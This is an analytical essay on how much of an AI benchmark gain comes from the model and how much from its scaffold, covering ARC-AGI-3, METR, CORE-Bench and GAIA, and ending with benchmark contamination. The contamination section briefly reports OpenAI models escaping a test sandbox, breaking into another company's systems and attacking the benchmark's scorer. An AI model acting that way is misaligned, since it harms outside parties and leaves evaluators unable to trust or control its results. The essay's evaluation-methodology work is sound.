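OpenAI published its experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 July 2026. The model's low official score on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had finished long video games such as Pokémon FireRed. After reviewing its attempts, they suspected the official scaffold's handling of memory. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%.

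The run with the new settings used about a sixth as many output tokens, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. According to OpenAI, the model thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The two settings are defaults in OpenAI's products and contain no knowledge of puzzle games. The official scaffold was therefore probably lowering the model's score.

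The size of the gain is less certain, because OpenAI has an interest in the result and the public games are easier than the private ones behind the official score. The squared scoring rule also magnifies improvements in efficiency. If the model had completed the same levels in both runs, cutting its moves by a factor of 1.7 would have been enough to raise its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. It probably completed more levels, though. In the game OpenAI shows on video, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the new settings.

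OpenAI changed both settings together. Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, changed one component at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. Besides the treatment of old turns and reasoning, the official Standard harness differs from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter in one more respect. Its prompt invites the model to write down anything it wants to carry forward. The mean scores were as follows:

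| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the two official scaffolds, without retaining any of the model's reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then erased much of that gain, and retaining the model's reasoning more than made up for the loss. Notes and retained reasoning may be partial substitutes, since both carry the model's conclusions from one step to the next. If so, the share of the gain due to each depends on what else the scaffold already does.

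These figures are fragile, as Lencevicius says. Each is the mean of one counted run on each of four games, which he chose partly because the gap there was already large. Two runs of the Standard harness on one game scored 58 and 18. For the third configuration, he replaced a run on the same game that had scored 71 with one that scored 18. Had he kept the earlier run, he would have attributed 35% of the gap to retained reasoning instead of 57%. The finding that summaries help a great deal on these games holds with either run.

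### METR's null result

In February 2026, METR reported a similar test with a very different outcome. Critics had suspected that METR was underestimating time horizons by using its usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, instead of commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR's scaffolds are simpler, or at least less specialised. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe adds the advisers and raters described above.

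METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Codex may have done worse than Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. Less formal tests of earlier models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had found no major improvement either.

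The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens than METR allowed, which was eight million per task for Opus 4.5 and sixteen million for GPT-5. When METR plotted results against tokens used, the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so it repeated that measurement with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed. METR describes no such rerun for Codex.

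METR lists several other limits. Its versions of the two products were rough and had some API timeouts. It thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might moderately improve the results. It tested Codex with GPT-5, and the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might suit that scaffold better, though METR doubts that switching would more than double the horizon. The products are also designed for a user who checks in during the work. METR's tasks have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help.

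According to a footnote in METR's report, preliminary measurements showed Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 doing better in Triframe. METR therefore seems to have compared each commercial product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model. This is a demanding comparison, and the result does not show that every simple loop would do as well.

### Why both results can hold

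OpenAI compared a scaffold that withheld the model's own conclusions with one that returned them, while METR compared scaffolds that were already good enough for long coding tasks with more elaborate ones. The two results are consistent, because removing a serious obstacle could triple a score even if further refinement added almost nothing.

The tasks also differ in how easily a model can recover information lost from its history. A coding agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model learns the rules by making moves and watching what happens, and no file records what it worked out. Lencevicius's artificial tasks suggest that losing history should therefore hurt performance far more in the games. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on METR's tasks, but one of METR's observations fits it. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function,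 Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in a script that didn't print the results, and it could not recover that information.

How much memory seems to help can depend on the scaffold it is added to. On the game SB26, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 5 in the Standard harness and 100 once the scaffold summarised old turns. But when Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 an ordinary coding scaffold, it did well on SB26 with or without their log. They explain that the game's current board shows most of what a player needs to know. The models differ, so this is only suggestive, but an experimenter who began with the coding scaffold would have concluded that memory hardly matters for this game.

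METR's test was also less able to detect a modest effect. Before METR revised its tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Using the same tasks in both scaffolds makes the comparison more precise than that interval, but a 30% improvement would still be hard to distinguish from none.

### Equal averages and unequal models

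A model can get the same average score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested several models on a revised version of CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks that require an agent to reproduce results from published papers using their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, so it failed seven tasks in each. But its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so it can have failed only one task in both scaffolds.

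If each scaffold's seven failures had fallen on the tasks at random, we'd expect between 11 and 12 disagreements. So the model's failure on a task in one scaffold is almost no help in predicting whether it would fail in the other. Some of the disagreement must be luck, since rerunning the model in the same scaffold would also change some outcomes. The reasoning settings also differed. But the kinds of failure suggest that the scaffolds themselves had an effect. Across the models tested, more than half of the failures in CORE-Agent came from computing the wrong quantity, while those in OpenCode were mostly timeouts, missing software and abandoned attempts. With Opus 4.5, a system that always picked the right scaffold for the task would have scored 100%.

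In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning solved 37 of the 39 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, a gap of 44 points. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of the gap to GPT-5.4 reading answers off images of charts, which it did for 56% of answers in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex. This often gave wrong answers when the original code had failed to run. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent. It led GPT-5.4 by 49 points there and trailed it by 2.5 in OpenCode, so comparing the two models in only one scaffold would have led to a wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

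Starace (2026), an independent researcher, designed *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* to measure such differences. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out.

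The widest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. That penalizes the model for a fault unrelated to its ability, but excluding the runs may also exclude some difficult questions, because the fault occurred when a web request returned a particular error. For GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, the gap was 6 points.

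Differences in tools may also explain a good part of the 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Opus 4.7 did about equally well in those two scaffolds, which shared a set of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner example because its tools stayed the same. On the harder questions, it scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater.

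Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Excluding the crashed runs, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A forecaster therefore can't assume that scaffold effects will fade as models improve, though they may fade on a given set of tasks as those tasks become easy for the models.

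Evaluators have begun to routinely run models in several scaffolds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues does this, and Harness-Bench crosses six scaffolds with eight models. On tau-bench, a test of tool use under a set of policies, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale of 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models. In contrast, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, which found that the ranking of systems stayed stable while absolute scores became harder to predict. Stable rankings are of little help in extrapolating trends, which depends on absolute scores.

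### Comparing curves of score against cost

The inference budget needs to be treated separately because a scaffold that calls the model ten times per step has ten chances to be right. Suppose scaffold A scores 40% at $1 per task and 45% at $10, while scaffold B scores 25% at $1 and 60% at $10. A leads by 15 points at $1 but trails by 15 at $10. If an evaluator tests A at $1 and B at $10, B appears 20 points better, and the evaluator can't tell from those two scores how much of the difference comes from the larger budget.

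The remedy is to run each scaffold at several budgets and plot score against cost. If the new scaffold's curve reaches the same scores at a lower cost but levels off at the same maximum, the scaffold has made the system more efficient. If it levels off at a higher maximum, the scaffold lets the system solve tasks that extra spending alone would not. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows part of such a curve by connecting one model's scores at different reasoning levels.

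With GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues' scaffold scored 41.2% on a single run and WorldModeler scored 45.1%, but WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many billed tokens (tokens weighted by price). For a little less than the cost of one WorldModeler run, Fox and colleagues could run their scaffold five times, and taking the best of the five runs for each game gives 60.1%. That figure is too generous because the official score is used to pick the best run. A fair score at that cost lies somewhere between 41.2% and 60.1%, depending on how well an agent could choose among its own attempts.

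Budgets can be measured in several units, and a change that lowers one measure can raise another. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, truncating the history reduced the number of tokens GPT-6 Luna used by 10 to 16% but made each episode about three to four times as expensive. This is because providers charge much less for text that repeats the start of an earlier request, and dropping old turns removes that repetition. Limits on moves can also affect scores. With Fox and colleagues' scaffold and a limit of 500 moves per game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% when they took the better of two runs. With a limit of 2,000 moves, it averaged 94.6% on single runs, at a cost of $1,500 for the set.

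A higher score at a lower cost is easiest to interpret, because extra spending can't explain the gain. OpenAI's experiment was one example, and GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are another, since ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the run with the higher score and $26,000 on the other. Much more often, the higher score is also the more expensive one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists two scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles: 37.6% at $2.20 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% at $30 per task for a scaffold that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The model, the scaffold and the budget all differ, so the 16-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

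### Reading a null result and a large one

If a fixed-model swap finds no difference, the forecaster should first ask how large a difference it could have missed. For example, if the standard error of the difference between two time horizons is half a doubling (an invented figure), a measured difference of zero is compatible with anything from a halving to a doubling of the horizon. A doubling takes more than four months at METR's 131-day rate. The result would therefore rule out a fourfold effect, but it would not justify treating the scaffold's contribution as zero in a forecast that has to be right to within a few months.

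METR's null result is good evidence that two models from 2025 were not very sensitive to the choice between two competent scaffolds. It doesn't show how much a bad scaffold would lower the score, or how much a scaffold nobody has built yet might raise it. Results for individual tasks help here. If both scaffolds fail on the same tasks, the model is probably the limit. If they fail on different ones, as on CORE-Bench, a better scaffold could raise the score with no change in the model.

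When a model scores very differently in two scaffolds, it makes sense to examine the weaker scaffold first, and a third scaffold can usually show which of the two is unusual. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, which might mean that Codex is exceptionally helpful or that CORE-Agent suits the model badly. It scored 84.6% in OpenCode, at a higher reasoning setting, which suggests that CORE-Agent accounts for most of the gap. If so, 51.3% is a poor baseline for measuring progress, because a later jump from it would mostly reflect a change of scaffold.

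Some large reported scaffold effects come from comparisons that change more than the scaffold. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, obtained with Claude Opus 5, to the model's official 30.16%, and presents the difference as intelligence that goes unused without a scaffold. But the 99.95% comes from 25 games, evidently the public ones, while official scores come from the harder private set. The scaffold, which adapts Fox and colleagues' code, may well raise the score a great deal. Measuring how much would require running Opus 5 on the same 25 games in the official scaffold and reporting the cost of both runs.

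A last check is to run a much weaker model in the new scaffold. If it scores close to the strong model on tasks where the strong model should do better, the scaffold itself is probably producing the score, as the script without a language model showed in Zhang and colleagues' case. If the weak model gains little and the strong one gains a lot, the scaffold depends on an ability that only the strong model has, and the gain comes from the model and scaffold together.

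## Dividing a gain when model and scaffold changed together

When a new model arrives with a new scaffold, a forecaster needs four scores to divide the gain, one for each model in each scaffold. Here is an invented example:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 70% |

The total gain is 60 points, from 10% to 70%, and the model's share depends on which change we make first. If we swap the model first, the score rises from 10% to 30%, so we credit the model with 20 points and the scaffold with the other 40. If we swap the scaffold first, the score rises from 10% to 20%, so we credit the scaffold with 10 points and the model with the other 50. The same four scores are used in both cases, but the model accounts for a third of the gain in the first order and five-sixths in the second.

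The two routes give different results because the model and the scaffold interact. In this example, the new scaffold adds 10 points to the old model's score but 40 to the new model's, which could happen if it included a programming tool that only the new model could use well. If it had added 10 points to both, the final score would have been 40% and both routes would have attributed 20 points to the model. A scaffold can also help the new model less than the old one, for example if it stores information for the model and the new model already takes good notes.

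A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have changed. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

model's part = ½ [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + ½ [S(new, new) − S(old, new)]

where S(new, old) is the score of the new model in the old scaffold. In the example this gives the model (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points, or 58%. The parts always add up to the total, which is convenient. But averaging amounts to giving each input half of the 30 points that appear only when both change, and nothing about the systems makes half the right fraction. It is more informative to report 20 points for the model alone, 10 for the scaffold alone and 30 for the combination. (With the inference budget as a third input, a full division would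 take eight runs and average over six orders.)

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize has published three of the four scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. They come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to developers' servers when it tests their models:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | missing |
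| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Provider Adapter retains the model's reasoning and summarises old turns, which the Standard harness does not.

If we swap the model first, the model accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points, or 60%, and the scaffold for the other 37.2. The Next Web calls 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison. It also notes that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post. That figure would raise the model's share only to 63%.

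The two Astra scores in the table come from different reasoning settings, however. Astra got 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, which is two settings lower. ARC Prize ran every setting in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
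| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The scaffold's effect on this model ranges from 36 to 81 points, depending on the setting. Reasoning effort changes the score much more in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter, where it has almost no effect. A plausible explanation is that extra reasoning lets the model work out again what the Standard harness has discarded, but this doesn't fit with the model scoring higher with no reasoning than with low effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the model still accounts for 60% of the gain.

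Some of the model's 54.9 points may reflect better note-taking. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only what it writes in its visible replies, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. This skill should add less to the score in a scaffold that also retains the model's reasoning.

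### Estimating the missing run

The other route requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's July experiment, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. If the same factor applied, Sol would score about 22.5% on the semi-private games. This route would then credit 14.7 points to the scaffold and 77.4 points, or 84% of the gain, to the model. Averaging the two routes credits the model with 72% of the gain. Split into three parts, the gain is 54.9 points from the model alone, 14.7 from the scaffold alone and 22.5 from combining them (which matches Sol's estimated score by coincidence).

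The scaling is a weak assumption because the factor varies between models. It is only 1.6 for Astra, partly because a score of 62.7% cannot triple, and nearly eight for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Lencevicius's four hand-picked games. OpenAI also built its own scaffold for the July experiment, and that scaffold may differ in details from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter.

It is unclear which set of games is harder. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the public games as intentionally easier than the semi-private ones, but the testing policy on ARC Prize's site in November described them as harder. The scores fit the June description better, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. But models that had practised on the public games would show the same pattern even if those games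 were harder.

ARC Prize could settle the matter by running Sol with the Provider Adapter. Astra's runs with that adapter cost between $17,000 and $23,000, and according to The Next Web, Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol. If Sol used as many tokens, the missing run would cost roughly $7,000 to $9,000. A cheaper option is to fill the table with scores from the public games, since OpenAI has published both of Sol's scores on them and ARC Prize has run Astra on them in both harnesses. The table would then apply to games that developers have been able to practise on.

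### The same gain in logits

A forecaster might prefer to divide the gain in logits. Sol's 7.8% is −2.47 logits, Astra's 62.7% is 0.52 and its 99.9% is 6.91. If we change the model before the scaffold, the model accounts for 2.99 of the 9.38 logits gained, or 32%. In percentage points, the model accounts for 60% of the gain with the same order of changes.

The result in logits also depends heavily on how close to 100% the last score is. Four slightly different figures are in circulation for Astra with the Provider Adapter:

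| Final score | Where it appears | Model's share in points | Model's share in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, and OpenAI's draft for the press | 60% | 44% |
| 99.9% | ARC Prize's report on Astra | 60% | 32% |
| 99.95% | ARC Prize's table of results | 60% | 30% |
| 99.99% | OpenAI's launch post | 60% | 26% |

The step from 98.6% to 99.9% is 2.65 logits, nearly as much as the improvement from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness. But ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so the 1.3-point gain could easily be luck.

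More fundamentally, logits apply to probabilities of success, but an ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency against a human baseline. If all levels counted equally, a system could score 62.7% by completing that share of levels at human pace, or by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline. In the second case, 62.7% is not a probability of success, so its logit doesn't represent the odds of any event.

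The score depends on which human baseline ARC Prize chooses. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline was the second-best human on each level, which made the measure depend partly on luck. In April the baseline became the median human. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the same update raised the most a single level could count for from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline, so a fast level can now make up for a slow one. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A stricter baseline or a lower cap would have reduced its score even if it had played identically.

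In practice, the score may behave more like a completion rate than the formula suggests. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people to solve games, but found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. Even so, points are a safer unit than logits for dividing a gain on this benchmark until counts of completed levels are available, because a rounding difference can change the answer a lot in logits.

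### Whether the Standard harness changed

The full 54.9-point gain can be attributed to the model only if ARC Prize tested Sol in July and Astra in September under the same conditions. At first sight, the conditions differed. The official scaffold OpenAI described in July left the model only a record of past moves with brief notes, whereas the Standard harness ARC Prize described in September lets a model carry forward notes it selects.

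However, the prompt had invited models to take notes since before either run. By 1 June, ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, often replied with only an action, which left them no notes to read later. It therefore changed the prompt to explain explicitly that the text of a reply would be carried forward, and said it would use this prompt from then on. The first official score for GPT-5.6 dates from 9 July, and ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no later change to the Standard harness, so the two scores are probably comparable. But ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* gives no version history, so a forecaster who needs to be sure would have to check the public code.

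The June prompt change matters more for older scores, because ARC Prize decided not to retest the six models it had already run, which would have cost about $40,000. The 0.50% from March therefore comes from the old prompt, and some of the rise since then may be due to the new one, especially for GPT and Gemini models.

The inference budget raises a more serious doubt. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, and ARC Prize announced a hard limit on spending per game after Opus 4.8 exceeded that cap. Astra's runs in the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000. If a spending limit stopped some of Sol's games early but none of Astra's, part of the 54.9-point gain is due to the difference in budget.

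### Which score belongs in a trend

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold measures a model more fairly. ARC Prize argues that general intelligence should need no special preparation, and that the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve a game and treats all developers alike. According to The Decoder, custom scaffolds are also excluded because the benchmark should measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who built a system around it.

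OpenAI answers that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that discards it uses a setup that no ChatGPT or Codex user has. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use its production settings, and says generic scaffolds had caused surprisingly low scores before.

Chollet's position is between the two. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

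Using one interface for every model doesn't guarantee parity either. The original wording of the June prompt, for example, held back GPT and Gemini models more than others. According to The Decoder, critics also suspected that ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

Production settings alone also don't make two scores comparable. The claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5 compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. Sol's scaled estimate of 22.5% would put it behind Opus 5.

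Using the same scaffold throughout is the most important requirement for a trend. The Standard harness gives a usable series for the fixed-conditions question: 1.5% for Opus 4.8 in June, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for Astra in September. The Provider Adapter suits the frontier question better because it is closer to how people will use the models. But its scores start at 99.9% in September, when the benchmark was already saturated under those conditions, so there is no trend to extend.

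A forecaster could easily combine scores from the two harnesses by mistake. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, without naming the harness. The scores are 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and a forecaster who drew a line through them would count the switch to the Provider Adapter as eight weeks of model progress. Later entries, such as 10.05% for Grok 4.7 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon, don't name the harness either, so a forecaster would have to look it up before plotting them.

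### Models trained with their scaffolds

One might object that it is a mistake to try to divide the gain between model and scaffold. If OpenAI trains a model to rely on its retained reasoning, the model has no capability separate from a scaffold. Asking how much of Astra's 99.9% is due to the model would be like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

The objection holds for a single score, but attribution concerns a change between two scores. We can't divide a rectangle's area between width and height, but we can say how much the area grows if only the width doubles. Similarly, the 54.9 points are the effect of replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness, which is well defined even if nobody would ever use either model there. Calculating this effect doesn't involve scaffold-free capability, so it doesn't matter here if that concept is meaningless.

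The objection does hold against calling 62.7% "the model's own" score and treating anything above it as a bonus, because the Standard harness is also a scaffold. ARC Prize takes a similar view of tools. It also ran Astra in Fox and colleagues' scaffold, where the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and it says those results measure the model and its tools together.

Training a model with a scaffold also makes the interaction between them larger, because the developer has trained the model to do well in that setup. The points that appear only in combination come from both the training and the software, so assigning them to either would be arbitrary. They belong in a forecast if future systems will also pair a model with the scaffold it was trained with, as commercial products almost certainly will.

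### Why past scores cannot separate the two

Even with years of existing scores from many systems, a regression can't separate the effects of model and scaffold if evaluators always ran new models in new scaffolds. Suppose scores rise by 0.6 logits a year and every model runs in a scaffold released at the same time as the model. Models might have improved by 0.6 logits a year and scaffolds not at all, or each by 0.3, or only the scaffolds by 0.6. All three fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help.

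Statisticians call two such variables collinear. The overlap is seldom perfect in real data, but a near-perfect overlap is almost as bad. If the release dates of models and scaffolds have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect is 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation. It would take about ten times as much data to bring the error back down to that level.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in METR's data and SWE-bench, models released after September 2024 are almost never run in scaffolds from before that date. These records therefore can't show whether a gain came from models or scaffolds. Evaluators can fix this by running some old models in new scaffolds and some new models in old ones. Even a few such runs help, because they are the only ones that pair a model and a scaffold from different periods.

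An item response model with a scaffold term, like that of Ge and colleagues, depends on the same kind of overlap. It can split coding scores into a model part and a scaffold part because some models appear in several scaffolds and some scaffolds with several models. But as Meng and colleagues point out, it does so at a single point in time. Extending the split over several years would require a chain of shared models and scaffolds from the earliest systems to the latest. Without that chain, one could add a logit to the estimate for every recent model, subtract one from the estimate for every recent scaffold, and predict the same scores.

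If the two parts really add up in logits, such a model can also fill in a missing run. For the ARC-AGI-3 table, the additive estimate is

logit S(Sol, Adapter) = logit S(Sol, Standard) + logit S(Astra, Adapter) − logit S(Astra, Standard)

which gives Sol 98% with the Provider Adapter if Astra's score there is 99.9%, or 78% if it is 98.6%. Both are hard to believe when Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings on the public games. The failure is partly due to treating efficiency scores as probabilities. It is also what Ge and colleagues warned might happen once developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

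### A benchmark without a scaffold

Another way to avoid collinearity is to use a benchmark that has no scaffold. Meng and colleagues chose LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems for which models write code directly from the problem statement. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. Fourteen of the models came out before OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and the other 52 came out with it or later.

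Their question was narrower than how much models had improved. They wanted to know whether newer models had gained more on hard problems than their general improvement would predict. They first estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, and then held that estimate fixed while fitting the results on the hard ones:

logit p = α × ability + problem effect + δ × (1 if the model is from the later period)

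Here α sets how strongly ability affects success on hard problems, and δ is the extra gain of the later models. When Meng and colleagues estimated both at once, the estimate of δ was unstable and could change sign, so they fixed α at a range of values and estimated δ for each. On the most conservative assumption, δ was about 0.40 logits, enough to raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to 25%.

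Better scaffolds can't explain this gain, since no scaffold was involved. The 0.40 logits measure only the extra gain on hard problems, beyond a rise in general ability that the analysis takes as given, so they are not the total contribution of models to progress.

Meng and colleagues also examined METR's data, where newer models' gains seem to come increasingly on longer tasks. A Rasch model with a single rising ability largely reproduces that pattern, because as models approach 100% on the short tasks, further improvement can show only on the long ones. A sudden rise in scores on hard tasks therefore need not mean that a new kind of ability has appeared.

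The result has several limits, most of which Meng and colleagues state. It comes from one contest programming benchmark, whose problems require short reasoning rather than days of independent work. OpenAI made 18 of the 66 models, and the result is sensitive to how the analysis groups models by developer. Most older models had ten attempts at each problem while reasoning models had only one, so the newer scores are noisier, though a simulation suggested that the method still works with this noise. Removing the scaffold also does not hold the inference budget constant, because reasoning models use many more tokens before they answer, and the analysis counts that as part of the model. The result does not reduce the uncertainty about how to divide gains between model and scaffold on agentic benchmarks, where the model acts in many steps.

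### Reporting bounds when runs are missing

When a run is missing, a forecaster can still work out what each possible score would imply. For Astra, the model-first route needs no guess and gives 60% in points. The scaffold-first route gives a share of (99.9 − x)/92.1, where x is Sol's unknown score with the Provider Adapter:

| Assumption about Sol with the Provider Adapter | x | Model's share, scaffold first | Average of both routes |
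|---|---|---|---|
| The new scaffold doesn't help Sol | 7.8% | 100% | 80% |
| Same ratio as on the public games | 22.5% | 84% | 72% |
| Same gain in logits as on the public games | 25.5% | 81% | 70% |
| Same gain in points as on the public games | 32.8% | 73% | 66% |
| Same score as on the public games | 38.3% | 67% | 63% |
| 15 points above the public score | 53.3% | 51% | 55% |
| As good as Astra | 99.9% | 0% | 30% |

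The first and last rows assume only that the new scaffold doesn't hurt Sol and that Astra is at least as good as Sol in it. These limits are too wide to be useful. OpenAI's experiment effectively rules out the last row, because Sol scored far below 99.9% on the public games. The row above it gives a generous upper limit for x, based on the 15-point difference between public and semi-private scores that ARC Prize tolerates when it verifies outside submissions, though that is a rule for accepting results and not a measured maximum.

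The forecaster can then fairly report that the model accounts for 60% of the gain in points if it is swapped first, and for 51% to 100% if it is swapped second, where the public-set ratio gives an estimate of 84%. The forecaster should also state the unit and the assumptions, because in logits even the model's share when swapped first ranges from 26% to 44%.

Often the only scores available are for the old model with the old scaffold and the new model with the new scaffold. These scores don't limit how much of the gain either change could explain, so the forecaster has to estimate a range from similar scaffold changes. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 60%, and changing the scaffold added 0 to 15 points in comparable tests. The model would then account for 5 to 20 of the 20 points, or 25% to 100% of the gain. If the forecast differs between the two ends of that range, it is worth paying to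 test one of the missing combinations.

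## Testing for contamination

Comparing scaffolds can show that a gain came with the new model, but not that the new model is more capable, because contamination may have raised its score. To correct for contamination, a forecaster needs to know whether the benchmark items reached the model and how many points that added. Most contamination tests address only the first question.

### How test items reach a model

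Contamination most familiarly occurs when a web crawl for training data collects a published benchmark with its answers. Some benchmark builders include a canary string in their files, a unique code that developers can search for to remove those files from the training data. This works only if every copy of the benchmark keeps the string and every developer filters for it.

Models can also learn the answers from the material behind a benchmark. SWE-bench's problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and developers train models on such code. Later versions of each project contain the fixes, and the release notes may describe them. A private test has the same weakness if its builders wrote it from published sources. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a clinical genomics test based on published case reports. A model trained on those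 reports may have learned the answers even if the test never leaked.

A semi-private set can leak because evaluators send it to developers' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports some risk of this for the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Another 120 tasks are kept fully private. A developer that paid for a benchmark may also have legitimate access to it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

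Finally, an agent can find the answer during the test, through web search or by other means. For example, a coding project's version history may still contain the commit that fixed the bug. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scorer.

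### How much contamination adds to a score

Let c be the share of items the model has seen, p its success rate on unseen items and m its success rate on seen ones. Then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cm

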